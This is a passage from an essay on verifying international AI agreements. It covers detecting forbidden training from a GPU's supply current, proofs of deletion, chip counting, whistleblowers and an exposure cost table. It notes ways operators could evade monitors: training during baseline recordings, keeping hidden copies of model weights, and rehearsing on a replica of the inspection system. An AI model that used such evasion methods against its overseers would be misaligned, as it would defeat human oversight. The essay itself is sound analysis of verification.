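Inspectors can also measure a chip's electricity use from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA graphics processor and recorded its current while it did permitted work. A program trained only on these recordings then checked the current for anything different. The test alternated permitted work with 188 episodes of forbidden training. The program detected all 188, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

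Kimpson notes that outsiders can measure such signals without the operator's cooperation, as a hidden guardian would need to, but this check relied on a sensor attached to the processor's power supply and on recordings made on the operator's hardware. The recordings serve the same purpose as the reference warhead. If the operator secretly runs training while the inspector makes them, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and never raise an alarm. Kimpson also tested only one processor and did not test against an operator who adapts to the detector.

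### How much works in late 2026

Politicians and commentators have made sweeping claims about what can be verified. AP's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Fox News that nobody could verify whether China kept its promises on AI: "we don't have trust and we can't verify." By contrast, Dong's opinion piece from Tsinghua University in Beijing, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

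The technical literature supports neither claim in full. Dong is right about some computations, since FlashProve and similar systems can prove a model's answers, though at a high cost. For training, however, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that rules based on computing power still depend on companies' self-reports because no technical method of verification exists. Sacks's claim conflicts with the Oxford group's work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds, even under pessimistic assumptions, that countries could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some of these agreements would need major investment in new infrastructure. Sacks's claim is therefore stronger about what governments could verify today than about what they could build.

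Most of the equipment is at an early stage. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. The *AViD Workshop 2026* account describes a prototype that repeats a model's computation despite differences in rounding. It also reports that current enclaves are generally unsuitable for running or training the most powerful models at scale, because those models fill several terabytes of memory. Workshop participants thought many of the methods were not yet ready to deploy at scale.

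*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a study by Shih, Song and ten colleagues for the Safe AI Forum, was published on 24 November 2026. It discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and says that the mechanisms "vary in maturity". They think practical arrangements acceptable to both countries would need further research and testing, and talks with public authorities and industry. Amodo, a firm that works on verification tools, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that leading figures from the major AI companies asked the US government in July to support the development of such tools. They would probably not have asked if they had thought the existing tools were sufficient.

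The US and Chinese governments haven't agreed to anything so ambitious. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, they made a plan at their September summit to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents and keep talking.

### The host's goodwill

Even finished equipment would depend heavily on the host. In the warhead protocol, the host supplies the detectors, the preloads and the warheads. In the data centre, the operator has to store all the data for years, produce whatever the inspector picks, and let her tap every cable. An operator who loses interest can stop doing any of this. The inspector would notice that the agreement had been broken, but she would have no evidence about what happened afterwards.

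Two rival governments would also have to watch the building that houses the servers. In the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doesn't trust enclaves alone to resist a hostile state. He calls for continuous monitoring of who enters, which devices they touch, whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals or sounds, and what happens around the site's perimeter. He also suggests that guards and inspectors come from varied backgrounds and watch one another.

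This complicates premise 4. The inspector learns almost nothing about the data centre's customers or its models, which may matter most to the company and its users. But to make that possible, she and her colleagues learn a great deal about the technicians' movements. An open guardian would likewise collect less information about customers and models but more about the people who work there. The exchange still seems good, since a few hundred technicians at a known workplace give up much less privacy than the millions of people whose conversations pass through it otherwise would.

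### Undeclared warheads and hidden copies

Both cases concern things the host has declared. In their slides, Glaser and Goldston raise the question of how inspectors could make sure that no covert warheads exist outside the scheme, which they call very important "but not discussed here". Cankaya and colleagues likewise exclude undeclared computers from the scope of their design.

Better cryptography wouldn't fill this gap. Suppose two countries each declare 100 genuine warheads. One has no others, and the other has ten more in a cave. Both can answer every challenge about the declared warheads in the same way, so an inspector who examines only those warheads can't tell the countries apart, however many rounds she asks for.

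The same argument shows why no ordinary proof can establish that somebody has deleted every copy of a file. Suppose two companies agree to destroy a dangerous AI model. The honest one deletes everything, while the other keeps a copy on a drive in a safe. The dishonest company can still send any message the honest one can, because nothing forces it to use the drive. The exception is information held in quantum states, which nobody can copy perfectly, but model weights and laboratory records are ordinary data. An ordinary proof also cannot establish that a guardian has kept no copy of what it saw.

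A company can prove the weaker claim that a particular machine no longer contains the file. Suppose the machine has exactly 80 gigabytes of memory. The inspector sends it 80 gigabytes of random numbers, which leave no room for anything else, and then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen places. If the company has kept one gigabyte of the old file, it is missing one eightieth of the random numbers and has a 1 in 80 chance of failing each question. After 400 questions, the inspector would catch it more than 99 per cent of the time. At the May workshop, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND proposed using tests of this kind to establish what a data centre is doing.

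The test works because the inspector knows how much memory the machine has and can require it to answer before it has time to fetch the numbers from elsewhere. She has no such knowledge of a drive in a safe, so somebody has to search outside the declared machines to find it.

### Searching for what nobody has declared

An open guardian could sometimes detect that something is undeclared without looking into many buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict the scale of AI training and rely on tracking AI chips. If factories had sold ten million advanced chips and inspectors could find 9.9 million in declared data centres, they would know that 100,000 were missing and could start their search with the buyers. Counting chips works because few companies can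 make them. It wouldn't work for a pathogen, which multiplies, or for a stolen AI model, which anyone can copy.

People can also report what they know. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists protection for whistleblowers as one of four ways to check on AI developers, alongside audits, software and hardware. An engineer who learns of a secret data centre can knowingly report it only to an open guardian, which she can also ask for protection. A hidden guardian might still overhear her telling a journalist.

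A guardian would otherwise have to look for physical traces, such as heat or chemicals. Openness doesn't help much with this, because a sensor works the same whether or not people know whose it is.

### People who refuse

Some people will refuse when an open guardian asks them for proof. The guardian could then watch them more closely, search them by force, or make cooperation a condition of buying certain goods, such as advanced chips or machines that make DNA. The last option is the least intrusive, but it affects only people who need those goods.

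A guardian that treated every refusal as a sign of guilt would make mistakes. Marleau and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein said he had wanted his neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons, which gave him a reason not to prove he had none. A company might refuse because it doesn't trust the inspector with its trade secrets, and a citizen might refuse on principle. They would then face the full surveillance that others had avoided. This is how the pressure to prove, described earlier, affects those who resist it.

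Technical faults create a similar problem. Cankaya notes that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was fraud, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. He recommends that the parties agree beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a clear verdict. A host that accepted a narrow check would then also be accepting a much wider one if the first failed.

### Whether the wider search cancels the saving

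Suppose a region has 1,000 laboratories and 100,000 other buildings, and that a full inspection of one building counts as 100 points of exposure and a narrow proof as 2. A hidden guardian inspects every laboratory in full, which adds up to 100,000 points. An open guardian gets proofs from 950 laboratories and fully inspects the 50 that refuse, which adds up to 1,900 + 5,000 = 6,900 points.

Both must also consider that somebody might be making a weapon in one of the other buildings. The table adds the search of those buildings to the totals.

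| Search of the other buildings | Hidden guardian | Open guardian | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 100,000 | 6,900 | 93% |
| A narrow sensor in each, at 1 point | 200,000 | 106,900 | 47% |
| Full inspection of each | 10,100,000 | 10,006,900 | Under 1% |

The open guardian saves 93,100 points in every row, so the search doesn't cancel the saving, but it can make the saving trivial by comparison. These figures may still overstate the benefit of openness, because a laboratory that proves its declared samples harmless could keep an undeclared freezer. If finding the freezer required a full inspection, the guardian would have to inspect the 950 cooperative laboratories too, and their proofs would have saved nothing.

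Defenders of openness can reply that cooperation also means fewer buildings need inspecting. Suppose the narrow sensors in the second row raise a false alarm in one building out of 100, or 1,000 buildings in all. A hidden guardian would have to inspect all 1,000, adding 100,000 points. An open guardian could ask the occupants first. If 900 of them could prove an innocent cause, it would inspect only the other 100 buildings, adding 1,800 points for the proofs and 10,000 for the inspections. The totals would then be 300,000 points for the hidden guardian and 118,700 for the open one, and the reduction would rise from 47 to 60 per cent.

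The reply is strong where most innocent causes of alarm are easy to document. A satellite might find 500 buildings that use as much power as a large data centre. If 480 are verified data centres, smelters and the like, the guardian has only 20 left to investigate.

But asking questions also warns the guilty, who might move a weapon before anyone searches the building. The guardian could watch the exits while it waited for an answer, though this would increase exposure. People who know the rules can also plan around them. Cankaya points out that an attacker could build a replica of the inspection system and practise on it in secret. Someone determined to cheat would probably avoid the declared sites altogether, so as checks at those sites improved, a larger share of the remaining danger would lie elsewhere.

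How much less an open guardian could watch therefore depends on what it is looking for. A secret project to train a powerful AI needs many scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so declarations and chip counts could leave few places to search. In Bostrom's worst case, where common materials are enough for mass destruction, people have no special equipment to declare, so the guardian would still have to watch almost every home.
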